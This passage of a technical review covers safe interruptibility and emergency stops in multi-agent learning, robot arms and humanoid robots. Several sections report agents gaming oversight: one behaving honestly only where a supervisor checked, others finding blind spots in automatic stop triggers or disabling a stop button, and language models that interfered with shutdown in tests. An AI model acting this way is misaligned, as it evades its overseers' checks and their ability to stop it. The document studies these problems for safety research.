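When several agents learn at once, interrupting one can change what the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, since it loses a little reward for doing so but gains more by travelling faster. If Adam later needs to brake for snow, he can't do so safely, although his controls still work.

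When several agents learn together, each agent's best policy can change as the others learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define safe interruptibility by how the agents learn. Every agent must still explore fully, and what it learns from a given state and set of actions must not depend on how likely interruptions are. Q-learning meets this condition if each agent observes what all the others do and learns a value for every combination of actions.

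Agents that observe only their own actions can fail because they cannot tell when interruptions to another agent change their rewards. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point when their choices match. If the second agent chooses each number half the time, the first earns 0.5 on average by choosing 0. If a supervisor then forces the second agent to choose 1 on half of all steps, the first agent's average for choosing 0 falls to 0.25.

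El Mhamdi and colleagues solve the problem by telling every agent when any agent has been interrupted and deleting those steps from the training data. In the example, the first agent's average returns to 0.5. This works because the decision to interrupt depends on the current state and the agents' choices, not on what happens next.

Deleting stopped steps can mislead the agent if people wait for the outcome before stopping it. Suppose a robot's shortcut takes it to the edge of a platform one time in ten, and its supervisor presses the button whenever it gets there. Deleting those steps makes the shortcut look perfectly safe. The Twizy's "undo" command was less likely to mislead the agent in this way because it was meant for stops unrelated to the agent's driving.

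### Automatic triggers

Automating the stop does not remove the agent's incentive to avoid it. The mathematics in Orseau and Armstrong's framework is the same whether a person signals the stop or a program triggers it on detecting a cliff.

But the agent may find different ways to prevent the stop. It can block a person's way to the button or, like Bob's car, make the person afraid to use it. A program can't be intimidated, but if it always responds to the same situation in the same way, the agent can learn by trial and error where it fails. The Road Runner agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker did not detect the danger, and the lunar lander avoided triggering a fixed limit on descent speed by staying in the air.

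Langlois and Everitt tested an automatic supervisor that checked an agent's policy in simulation before letting it act in reality. The agent could choose either setting, and in each it could do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the task honestly earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned 1 point more in each setting. If the agent chose reality and its policy exploited the flaw during the simulated check, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

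| Algorithm | Chosen setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Safe Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat, but is stopped | −2.6 |
| Standard Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat, but is stopped | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Cheats | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and a rule that, 10% of the time, sent the agent to the setting it had not chosen. An agent that chose reality and always worked honestly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy did better by behaving well only where the supervisor checked. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are preferable here despite their low scores, because their open attempts to cheat reveal the flaw in the reward.

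*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) describes an automatic interruption that gives the agent no incentive to avoid or disable it. The method returns the agent to its starting state with a fixed probability on every step, whatever the agent is doing, and the learning algorithm doesn't learn from the reset itself. When the algorithm stores its values in a table, the resets don't change the best policy. But they don't respond to danger, so they can't serve as an emergency stop.

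A designer can also put the stop out of the agent's reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines interruptibility partly as the agent being unable to tamper with the controls, and recommends that the controls operate outside the agent's reasoning. This would keep the agent from disabling the button in Riedl and Harrison's grid, but not from behaving well only during a check or finding a danger that the trigger misses.

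### Permanent shutdown

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover interruptions after which the agent keeps learning. A permanent shutdown ends the agent's chance to earn reward, so another approach is to train agents not to prefer long episodes to short ones.

Thornley and colleagues (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, 2025) tested this with simple agents in grid worlds. Their reward function penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing the same episode length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random and to collect as much reward as it can at each length. Cullen and colleagues (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and language models, and found that the behaviour carried over to new situations.

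Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that training agents to be neutral about episode length can make them much less useful. In one of his examples, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five, giving it time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral agent does so only half the time, however many coins it misses. The neutral agent doesn't prefer longer episodes, but it still delays its own shutdown whenever it presses the button.

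In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that some language models interfered with shutdown in tests. However, Thorstad argues that the evidence is too limited to show that future models would do so when the consequences were catastrophic.

### Stops that the agent should learn to avoid

Safe interruptibility would be the wrong aim for much of the training described so far. The Twizy earned reward only for distance, so an agent that ignored the safety driver's interventions would have had no incentive to stay on the road. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly. That assumption is false for the Twizy, and also for RLIF, where the interventions are the only reward.

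Whether the agent should learn from a stop depends on why it happened. A stop caused by rain or another road user is little evidence of how well the agent was acting, so the algorithm should ignore it. If a person stops a robot because it is about to hit something, and the reward does not already account for the collision, the agent should learn to avoid the situation.

An agent should avoid the stop by acting safely, not by interfering with it, but a penalty for each stop does not distinguish between the two. Saunders and colleagues could safely penalise their Pong agent for every blocked action because the agent could only move a paddle, which gave it no way to keep the overseer from blocking its actions. A mobile robot that shares a room with its supervisor has more ways to prevent a stop, so its designer also has to keep the button and the path to it out of the robot's control.

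## Robot arms: learned triggers in place of human interventions

A robot arm learning to push a memory module into a motherboard often gets stuck beside the slot or presses against its edge. Ending the episode would waste an attempt that had nearly succeeded, so operators usually take over, move the arm to a better position and hand back control. This speeds up learning, but someone has to watch the arm throughout. Several newer systems automate most of these takeovers.

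### An operator beside the arm

Much of this work builds on HIL-SERL, a system that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, an operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations and about 1,200 examples of success and failure. These examples train a classifier to recognise a finished task from camera images, and the arm receives a reward only when the classifier detects one.

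During training, the operator watches the arm and can take over for a number of steps with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves in three dimensions. One episode can include several takeovers. HIL-SERL uses the operator's actions as extra training data and, unlike RLIF, does not penalise the policy for takeovers.

The algorithm keeps two stores of data, one for demonstrations and one for everything that happens during training, and draws half of every training batch from each store. Takeover steps go into both stores, while the policy's own steps go only into the second. Suppose the first store holds 2,000 demonstration steps and 1,000 takeover steps, and the second holds the same 1,000 takeover steps and 9,000 of the policy's own. The algorithm then samples each takeover step about 4.3 times as often as each of the policy's own steps.

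The trained arms succeeded in every test trial of every task, while imitation learning with a comparable amount of human data had an average success rate of 49.7%. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt with two arms took six hours. The share of steps under the operator's control fell to zero as the policies improved.

Takeovers were essential for some tasks. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations, the arm inserted the memory module in only 48% of trials and never fitted the car dashboard panel. But takeovers do not suit every task. A person could not practically correct a movement as fast as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, so the arm learned that task from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts.

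### Takeovers and emergency resets

In *HiL-ResRL*, Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) let the operator of a robot arm either take over or trigger an emergency reset. Their system starts with a policy trained by imitation, and a smaller policy learns to adjust its movements. During a takeover, the operator makes the adjustments instead, and the episode continues. If the arm is in danger or too badly stuck for a takeover to help, the operator signals a failure and the system resets.

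Like the safety driver's interventions in the Twizy, this reset gives the algorithm no example of what to do instead. The operator also decides whether an attempt has succeeded, because the camera images do not always show whether a plug is fully in its socket.

The arm also stops automatically if a joint reaches its limit or the force on the arm is too high. During an hour of training on a plug with several pins, it stopped this way 15 times when it learned alone and twice when an operator helped. This is a small comparison on one task, but it suggests that timely takeovers by the operator can prevent emergency stops.

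### When to take over

An operator who corrects every small mistake can slow learning down. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) report that the timing of takeovers was critical for all the reinforcement learning methods they trained. They found that too many takeovers made the policy rely on help, so they gave their operators these guidelines:

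- Control the arm for the whole of the first three to five episodes, and complete the task each time.
- After that, if the arm goes badly off course, let it explore until the episode times out.
- If it goes wrong twice in the same place, take over earlier in the next episode, where the deviation begins.
- After five failed episodes in a row, complete one whole episode by hand.

Zhao and colleagues drew the guidelines from experience and did not test them by training the same policy with different timings. Their closest test compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one on a task in which the arm pushes a T-shaped block. The skilled operator took 99 steps on average, and the unskilled one took 125. Their method, which copies people more closely where their actions are consistent, succeeded about 74% of the time across the two operators. An imitation method averaged 63%, with a lower confidence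 bound of 40%. The operators differed in both timing and steering skill, so the test cannot separate their effects.

The earlier plug-insertion test gives clearer evidence about timing, because its automatic rule worked best when it interrupted the arm moderately often.

Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly using long takeovers to finish the task, because the critic then overestimates the value of states, especially early in training. The critic may be learning from successes that the policy could not yet achieve alone.

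People's corrections are also imperfect. In the study of eight human supervisors, Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that the person's action was better than the arm's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the task and participant. An automatic system therefore does not need to be perfect to be a useful substitute.

### Rules based on one demonstration

Liu and colleagues designed AutoSERL, which keeps an arm near a single demonstration, by examining when HIL-SERL needs an operator. They found that the arm may hover around one spot, keep moving away from its target because its value estimates are wrong, or run into an obstacle. AutoSERL's moving zone is meant to address all three problems.

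The arm can still jam against the object it is working on, so AutoSERL has a second rule. At each step it finds the point on the demonstration closest to the arm. If this point is less than 5 mm from where it was 20 steps earlier, and the arm is in the part of the path where it should be making contact, the system treats the arm as stuck. It moves the arm back to a safe point and replays that part of the demonstration.

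AutoSERL needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. It learned to hang a spoon on a hook in 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL. The second rule was essential in the two insertion tasks. With the moving zone alone, the arm did worse than with no help, because the zone could guide it into positions where it got stuck.

The rule for a stuck arm can also cause false stops, since an arm making small, careful movements may look stuck. Liu and colleagues give this as one reason performance on the drawer task declined when the automatic help stayed on throughout training.

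### UniIntervene: detecting a stall from estimated progress

AutoSERL measures progress by the arm's position along one path. *UniIntervene* (June 2026) instead learns to estimate progress from camera images:

1. Before training, a network learns to give each moment of an episode a value between 0 and 1. In recorded successes, the target rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In recorded failures, it stays at 0.
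2. During training, this network estimates the current value, V. A second network predicts what the policy's proposed action will lead to.
3. The system uses this prediction and the recent changes in V to estimate a risk, R, that the arm has stalled.
4. If the risk reaches a threshold, the system searches a memory of past episodes for a similar situation that led to a high value. A recovery policy then moves the arm towards that high-value state for eight steps.
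5. The task policy resumes control, and the algorithm adds the recovery steps to its training data.

The risk compares recent progress with an expected gain of 0.005 per step:

R_t = (1 − V_t) × [(0.005 − ΔV_t) + 0.9(0.005 − ΔV_{t−1}) + 0.9²(0.005 − ΔV_{t−2}) + …]

Here ΔV_t is the latest change in value, V_t − V_{t−1}, and the sum covers the last eight changes. The factor 0.9 gives older changes less weight. An arm that gains 0.005 on every step would finish in 200 steps. The two successful episodes the paper illustrates took 42 and 95 steps, so a gain of 0.005 per step is a lenient standard.

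The system converts its estimate of R to a score between 0 and 1, using the same S-shaped function as the model of the impatient car passenger. It intervenes when the score is at least 0.5, which happens when the estimated R is at least 0.

The table applies the formula to invented sequences, using three changes instead of eight.

| Last four values | Pattern | R | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
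| 0.30, 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 | Steady progress | −0.026 | No |
| 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.35 | One small drop | −0.018 | No |
| 0.36, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | Stall | 0.009 | Yes |
| 0.36, 0.35, 0.34, 0.33 | Steady decline | 0.027 | Yes |

In the second row, the latest change is −0.01, which contributes 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015. The two earlier gains of 0.03 contribute −0.025 each, or −0.0225 and −0.02025 after weighting. The three terms sum to −0.02775, and multiplying by 1 − 0.35 gives about −0.018. The earlier progress outweighs the drop, so the arm can back off briefly to improve its grip without triggering a takeover.

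The factor 1 − V_t is meant to reduce the risk near the end of a task. But it cannot make a positive R negative, so with this threshold the formula also triggers an intervention for a stall just before the finish. The values in the examples are also close to 0, so a small error in the estimate could change the decision. The system's training includes labelled examples of declines, plateaus and sudden drops, which may make the decision more reliable than the formula alone.

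### Less human control, but uncertain gains in success

*UniIntervene* compares HIL-SERL with and without the new system on five real tasks. Human control is the share of training steps in which a person controlled the arm.

| Task | Human control: HIL-SERL | Human control: with UniIntervene | Success: HIL-SERL | Success: with UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an eggplant | 28.7% | 10.0% | 90% | 95% |
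| Inserting a tube | 30.2% | 15.8% | 60% | 70% |
| Inserting a memory module | 32.3% | 12.1% | 85% | 95% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 30.5% | 10.9% | 85% | 90% |
| Folding a towel | 49.8% | 24.1% | 85% | 90% |
| Average | 34.3% | 14.6% | 81% | 88% |

Human control fell in every task, by more than half on average. This result is the stronger of the two because its figures come from three training runs.

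The paper reports an 8.6% improvement in success, which is the relative increase from 81% to 88%. The absolute increase is 7 percentage points. Each task had only 20 test episodes, so the gain on each was one or two extra successes. Across all five tasks, successes rose from 81 to 88 out of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Tests on two of the tasks support using a trend instead of reacting to a single low value. When the system did not track the trend, human control rose from 11.1% to 16.9%, and success fell from 95% to 85%.

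A competing method that tried to predict failures left more work for the operator, who controlled 24.6% of steps on average. Its predictions were poor for the memory module, where a near miss looks much like a successful insertion.

### UniIntervene++: deciding when to hand back control

Before the task policy starts training, UniIntervene learns when to intervene, and what it learned then stays fixed. But a policy needs less help as it improves, so *UniIntervene++* (October 2026) keeps learning throughout the policy's training when to intervene and when to return control.

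A scheduler chooses which of three controllers will move the arm for the next stretch of steps:

- the task policy
- a trajectory corrector, which moves the arm towards a point on a successful demonstration
- CodePolicy, which follows a task plan made of simple movements and gripper actions, based on the estimated positions of the objects

When the stretch ends, the scheduler chooses again, so it can return control to the policy or continue to help. It learns the value of each choice with a form of Q-learning. Its reward for a stretch of k steps is

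R = task reward − c_help − c_time × min(k/K, 1)

The penalty c_help applies only when one of the two helpers is in control. The other penalty, c_time, discourages long stretches, and K sets the length at which it reaches its maximum. Helping is therefore worthwhile only if it increases the expected task reward by at least as much as it adds in penalties.

A scheduler that finds a reliable helper early may keep choosing it and never detect that the policy has improved. Orseau and Armstrong's agent had a similar problem when a supervisor's interruptions always prevented it from trying an action. UniIntervene++ therefore periodically tests the policy without automatic help.

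To pass, the policy must make enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. For example, if the demonstration covers 10 cm in the same number of steps and the required share is 70%, the arm must advance at least 7 cm along the path. Sideways movement does not count. Finishing the task also counts as a pass. The tests become longer after several passes in a row, and shorter if the arm strays too far or a safety intervention is needed.

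In a task where the arm had to move a ring from one place to another, the scheduler returned control to the policy as it improved. The policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% as its success rate rose from 0 to 88.33%. The researchers did not evaluate the system without the periodic tests, so it is unclear how much those tests contributed.

The table gives averages over five tasks, with 60 test episodes per task.

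| Method | Human control | Success |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

These figures can't be compared with those in the June paper because the tasks differ. In this comparison, UniIntervene++ had by far the least human control and the highest average success, although the original UniIntervene was better at wiping a whiteboard.

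With UniIntervene++, people or programs still controlled the arm for 56.04% of training steps, about the same as the operator's share with HIL-SERL. The main change was that programs provided almost all of the help.

Much of that help depended on CodePolicy. Without CodePolicy, the arm never succeeded in either of the two tasks used for this test. Without the trajectory corrector, the arm succeeded in about half the trials. The 0.77% figure excludes any work needed to prepare CodePolicy for a new task.

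CodePolicy also helped with a problem that AutoSERL could not solve. In one ring-transfer episode, AutoSERL's gripper closed without catching the ring. AutoSERL moved the arm back to the demonstrated path but did not reopen the gripper, so the arm continued without the ring. UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper and tried again.

A scheduler that chose controllers at random with fixed probabilities achieved 75% success on the ring task and 80% on towel folding, compared with 88.33% and 85% for the learned scheduler. Learning when to help therefore seems useful, but having suitable helpers made a larger difference.

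### Lack of progress is not the same as danger

AutoSERL's second rule and UniIntervene's trigger detect a lack of progress, and UniIntervene++ favours the controller with the lowest predicted cost of completing the task. Human supervisors likewise tended to step in when the arm stalled. These methods differ from aborting when a robot may be unable to return to its starting state, and from the Atari Blocker, which learned which actions a person considered unacceptable.

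Progress is not a reliable sign of safety. A progress estimate could keep rising as an arm moves quickly towards its target, until the arm hits something, and a stalled arm may be safe. These systems therefore need separate protection. HIL-SERL has a low-level controller that limits how hard the arm can push, and HiL-ResRL stops the arm when the force is too high.

Both versions of UniIntervene also keep a human override. In the original system, a person can take over when the situation is unsafe or unlike anything in the training data. In UniIntervene++, the override is outside the scheduler and can interrupt any of the three controllers. Most human takeovers happened early in training, when the inexperienced policy could enter unsafe states.

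The share of steps under human control does not measure how long a person has to watch. In the ring task, a person controlled the arm for 0.30% of about 131 minutes of training, or roughly 24 seconds. If the override is the main protection against an unexpected danger, someone still has to be ready to use it for the other 130 minutes, with the same risk of complacency as in the Tempe crash. The two UniIntervene papers do not report how long operators spent watching or how many collisions occurred.

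## Humanoid robots: when stopping can cause a fall

A robot arm bolted to a table can usually stop wherever it is and wait for someone to decide what to do next, but a walking humanoid can't, because in the middle of a step its weight is moving forward over one foot. If the motors lose power then, it falls. An emergency stop for a humanoid therefore has to be a controlled movement, and that movement can fail.

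### The industrial emergency stop

The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function that a person starts with a single action. This definition is narrower than the one used so far because it excludes automatic triggers. The stop must be available at all times and override the machine's other operations. It must stay in effect until someone resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The standard treats the stop as a backup to guards and other safeguards, not a replacement for them.

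Two further requirements are hard to meet with a humanoid. The stop must not create additional hazards, and a person must be able to press the button without first considering what will happen.

A related standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three ways of stopping in its European edition:

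- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately, so the machine stops without control.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

The 1996 edition of ISO 13850 allowed only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, so the motors always ended up without power.

### Why cutting the power is dangerous

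Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid can cause a fall that is more dangerous than the original hazard. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) give the average humanoid's height as 163 cm and weight as 66 kg, and warn that a robot this heavy could trap a small child or an elderly person when it collapses.

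A Category 1 stop only delays the fall, unless the robot first sits down, lies down or reaches a support. A Category 2 stop lets the robot stay on its feet, but leaves power on in a machine that may have just malfunctioned. Any controlled stop also relies on the robot's sensors, motors and balance software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop.

ISO has not yet finished a safety standard for such machines. Its committee draft, *Robotics*, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. Novanta, which belongs to the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work on the standard began in July 2025 with a three-year timeline.

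### The probability of a safe stop

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, replace the power cut with a fallback controller, a second policy that brings the robot to a stable pose. In their experiments, that pose is standing with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set position. They then ask which starting states allow the controller to succeed.

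They define the stoppability of a state x as

V(x) = the probability that the robot reaches the stable pose within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation on the way, if the stop begins in x

A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold α. With α = 0.95, for example, the fallback controller must succeed at least 95% of the time. The stoppable states form the "safe-stoppable envelope". Eysenbach and colleagues' robots used a similar estimate to abort a trial when they might not be able to return to the start, but here the humanoid only has to reach a safe pose.

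Whether a robot can stop safely depends on its fallback controller as well as its state. Suppose a robot is reaching between two shelves. A controller that immediately raises the arms will hit the upper shelf, while one that steps back first may stop the robot safely. Engineers can therefore increase the range of states from which a safe stop is possible by improving the fallback controller, without changing the task policy.

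### Simulated stops as training labels

A camera or a tilt sensor can detect a fall as it happens, but the only direct way to find out whether a state is stoppable is to attempt the stop. On a physical robot, this would mean thousands of attempts, many of them ending in a collision. Sun and colleagues use a simulator instead:

1. The robot performs its task, and the system records its states.
2. The simulator starts from one of these states and runs the fallback controller.
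3. The state receives the label 1 if the robot reaches the stable pose safely, and 0 otherwise.
4. A neural network, called the monitor, learns to predict the label from the state.

Each state gets only one simulated stop, so its label is either success or failure. The network can still learn probabilities because it trains on many similar states. If the stop succeeds from 80 out of 100 of them, the best prediction for that group is 0.8.

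The robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 controllable joints. It had to pick up an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and release it. During runs on the physical robot, an augmented-reality headset overlaid a virtual environment on it. The system checked for collisions in the simulator, so the robot did not have to hit anything.

Most of the unsafe labels came from collisions rather than falls. The fallback controller had no information about the surroundings, and typically the robot's legs stayed still while its upper body hit something. The experiments therefore mainly test whether the monitor can predict collisions during a stop, and provide less evidence about falls.

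### More labels near the boundary

Many states in a run are easy to classify. A robot walking across open floor can nearly always stop, so another hundred examples of this add little. The useful examples lie near the boundary of the envelope, where a small change in position determines whether the stop succeeds.

The training method, PRISM (Proactive Refinement of Importance-sampled Stoppability Monitors), searches for that boundary in rounds. It trains a first monitor on evenly spaced states from three runs, then tests it on a fixed set of labelled states to find the region where the monitor's errors are largest. In three new runs, it takes many closely spaced states from that region and few from elsewhere, labels them and trains the monitor again.

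The table compares PRISM with even sampling. The last two columns show the share of unsafe and safe states that each monitor classified correctly.

| Test | Sampling | Runs | Simulated stops | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulated robot | Even | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulated robot | Even | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
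| Real G1 | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Real G1 | Even | 20 | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Real G1 | Even | 33 | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

In simulation, PRISM did almost as well as even sampling on the same 54 runs while using about 42% fewer stops. It did better than even sampling when both used a similar number of stops, but this result is harder to interpret because PRISM's data came from 24 more runs and so covered more varied behaviour.

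On the real robot, PRISM correctly identified 94.1% of unsafe states, compared with 93.3% for even sampling on the same runs, and 70.0% of safe states, compared with 77.3%. A more cautious threshold could produce the same pattern, so these figures do not show that PRISM separates safe states from unsafe ones better.

The real-robot test used five runs that the monitor had not seen. The states came from the robot, but the labels came from simulated stops, so the 94.1% measures how well the monitor predicts the outcome of a stop in simulation. If the simulated outcome is wrong, a wrong prediction can still count as correct.

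### Judging a stop command or triggering a stop

Sun and colleagues propose two uses for the monitor. When a person presses the stop button, the monitor can estimate whether the fallback controller would succeed from the current state. It can also run continuously and automatically trigger a stop before the robot leaves the envelope, which makes it a learned stop rule.

The first use may conflict with ISO 13850, which requires an emergency stop to override the machine's other operations. If the monitor predicts that the stop will fail, the robot might wait half a second until both feet are on the ground. That could prevent a fall, but the person pressed the button because something was already wrong, perhaps because the robot was about to hit someone. A designer would have to show that the delay is part of stopping safely and put a firm limit on it.

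The second use needs a high threshold, because the monitor triggers a stop when its estimate falls below α. If α were 0.5, the stop would not begin until it was more likely to fail than succeed, whereas at 0.95 the robot would still have a good chance of reaching the stable pose.

About 35% of the states sampled evenly from the G1's real runs were unsafe, although the robot was doing its job normally. In simulation, the danger was concentrated when the robot picked up the object or put it down. A monitor that stopped the robot whenever it was about to leave the envelope would probably interrupt it each time it reached for the object. A policy still in training would then miss the most useful training experience, much as false stops kept the lunar lander from practising its landing. A fallback controller that takes the surroundings into account would probably work better here.

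Sun and colleagues leave the connection between the monitor and the robot's controls to future work. They measured how well the monitor classified states, not how many accidents it prevented.

### Why most alarms can be false

The monitor missed 5.9% of unsafe states on the real G1 and raised an alarm in 30% of safe ones. What these rates mean in practice depends on how common unsafe states are. Suppose that 1% of states are unsafe. Out of 1,000 states, 10 are unsafe and the monitor catches about 9 of them. Of the 990 safe states, it flags 30%, or 297. About 97% of its alarms are then false:

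297 / (297 + 9.4) = 0.97

The table repeats the calculation for other shares of unsafe states.

| Share of states that are unsafe | Correct alarms per 1,000 states | False alarms per 1,000 states | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (as in the G1's runs) | 329 | 195 | 37% |
| 10% | 94 | 270 | 74% |
| 1% | 9 | 297 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 300 | 99.7% |

As the robot and its fallback controller improve, unsafe states should become rarer, so a larger share of alarms should be false unless the monitor improves too. The same is true of any stop rule meant to detect rare events.

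These are shares of states, not of separate stops. Neighbouring states are similar, so one false alarm may last for many steps in a row. But a single alarm is enough to interrupt a run, and one of the simulated runs lasted about 7,500 steps. Requiring several alarms in a row would filter out brief errors but delay the stop.

### Choosing the threshold

Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms makes the monitor miss more unsafe states. Sun and colleagues tested this in simulation with equal numbers of safe and unsafe states. The last column adds the share of alarms that would be false if only 1% of states were unsafe.

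| Threshold α | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised | False alarms at 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% | 97% |
| 0.49 | 98.44% | 78.56% | 96% |
| 0.51 | 96.46% | 88.32% | 92% |
| 0.53 | 94.05% | 93.58% | 87% |
| 0.55 | 89.14% | 96.82% | 78% |
| 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% | 58% |

Even at 0.57, most alarms would be false, and the monitor would miss nearly one unsafe state in five.

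In these results, a lower threshold makes the monitor more cautious. Under the paper's own definition, however, a state must score at least α to count as stoppable, so a higher threshold is more cautious. The two probably differ because the network in this test output the probability that a stop would fail. One of the paper's plots also uses positive scores for unsafe states. Anyone who reused the published thresholds with the published definition would make the monitor less cautious when they meant to make it safer.

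The scores are also hard to read as probabilities. More than a third of the safe states scored between 0.47 and 0.57, which would mean roughly even odds of a failed stop. But Sun and colleagues describe the outcomes in this task as nearly deterministic, so most true probabilities should be close to 0 or 1.

One possible cause is that training weights safe and unsafe examples differently. If a stop succeeds 90% of the time from some state and each failure counts three times as much as a success, the network learns 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 instead of 0.9. The designer must therefore choose the threshold by testing, rather than setting it to the desired success rate.

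### A floor with more grip

Sun and colleagues also changed the simulated physics without retraining the monitor. Stiffer or looser joints and stronger or weaker motor responses made almost no difference. Higher friction between the robot and the ground reduced the share of unsafe states that the monitor detected from 88.8% to 74.7%, while its accuracy on safe states barely changed.

On a normal floor, the robot's feet slip slightly as it brakes, which absorbs some of its momentum. On a floor with more grip, the feet don't slip, and the body tips over the edge of the foot. The training data contained few or no falls of this kind.

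Of 1,000 states under the default settings, 305 were unsafe, and the monitor recognised about 271 of them. With high friction, 368 were unsafe, and it recognised about 275. High friction therefore added 63 unsafe states but only about 4 correct alarms. If the monitor did as well as before on the original kinds of failure, it missed nearly all the new ones. These falls are the most important for a humanoid's stop to avoid, and a robot could meet the same conditions by walking from polished concrete onto a rubber mat.

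### Does 99% accuracy meet the industrial standard?

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Sun and colleagues argue that a monitor that recognises over 99% of unsafe states meets the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. A table from the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs shows that SIL 2 allows up to one dangerous failure per 100 demands for a safety function that has to act no more than once a year. At a threshold of 0.47, the monitor missed 0.62% of unsafe states, which is within that limit.

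But the 1% limit applies to the whole safety function, from the sensors to the motors. Pepperl+Fuchs advises that a single component should use no more than a tenth of the limit, which leaves 0.1% for the monitor. The monitor's miss rate of 0.62% is about six times that. On the real G1, its miss rate was 5.9%, which would exceed the limit for the entire function.

A humanoid at work would also need the monitor far more than once a year. For frequent use, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 2 allows fewer than one per million hours. If the robot entered an unsafe state ten times an hour and the monitor missed 0.62% of them, it would miss one about every 16 hours. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the monitor met the SIL 2 limit, engineers would need about 3 million hours without a failure, or 340 years with one robot. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial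 Intelligence* (2020) notes that so many failure-free hours are hard to accumulate in practice.

A SIL also requires more than a low failure rate. According to ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, the hardware must tolerate faults to a specified degree, and the engineers must have designed and built the system by suitable methods. The second condition is hard for a neural network to meet. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), IEC 61508 recommends against AI at SIL 2 and above, partly because its behaviour is hard to predict and verify. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, but not what it will learn.

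Recognising an unsafe state does not reduce the risk by itself either, because the fallback controller that normally stops the robot is likely to fail in that state. To prevent harm, the robot must stop earlier or have another response available.

### Two estimates and a fallback for the fallback

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (September 2026) presents Safe-Stop, a system that gives the robot an alternative when a stop is unlikely to work. Safe-Stop has a learned stop policy and two networks that estimate whether that policy can succeed from the current state.

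The first network learns from the outcomes of actual stop attempts, as the PRISM monitor does. The second learns a reach-avoid value, which describes how much room for error the robot has. Such values commonly follow a rule of the form

V(s) = min(g(s), max(l(s), V(s′)))

Here g(s) is positive while the robot is safe, l(s) is positive once it has stopped, and s′ is the next state. Suppose a robot passes through three states as it stops, with safety margins g of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. Only the last counts as stopped, with l = 0.2. Working backwards gives values of 0.2 for the last state and 0.1 for the middle one. The first state's value is also 0.1, because the narrowest margin on the way determines it. If the robot fell in the middle state, with a margin of −0.1, the first state's value would also be −0.1, even though the robot was still upright there.

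Safe-Stop attempts the stop only if both networks classify it as feasible. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the motors resist movement so that the robot sinks to the ground instead of crashing down. If, hypothetically, each network misclassified 10% of feasible stops and 10% of infeasible ones, and their errors were independent, the system would attempt only 1% of the infeasible stops but would also give up on 19% of the feasible ones. The errors probably overlap, since both networks evaluate the same stop policy, so the system would attempt more than 1% of the infeasible stops and give up on fewer than 19% of the feasible ones.

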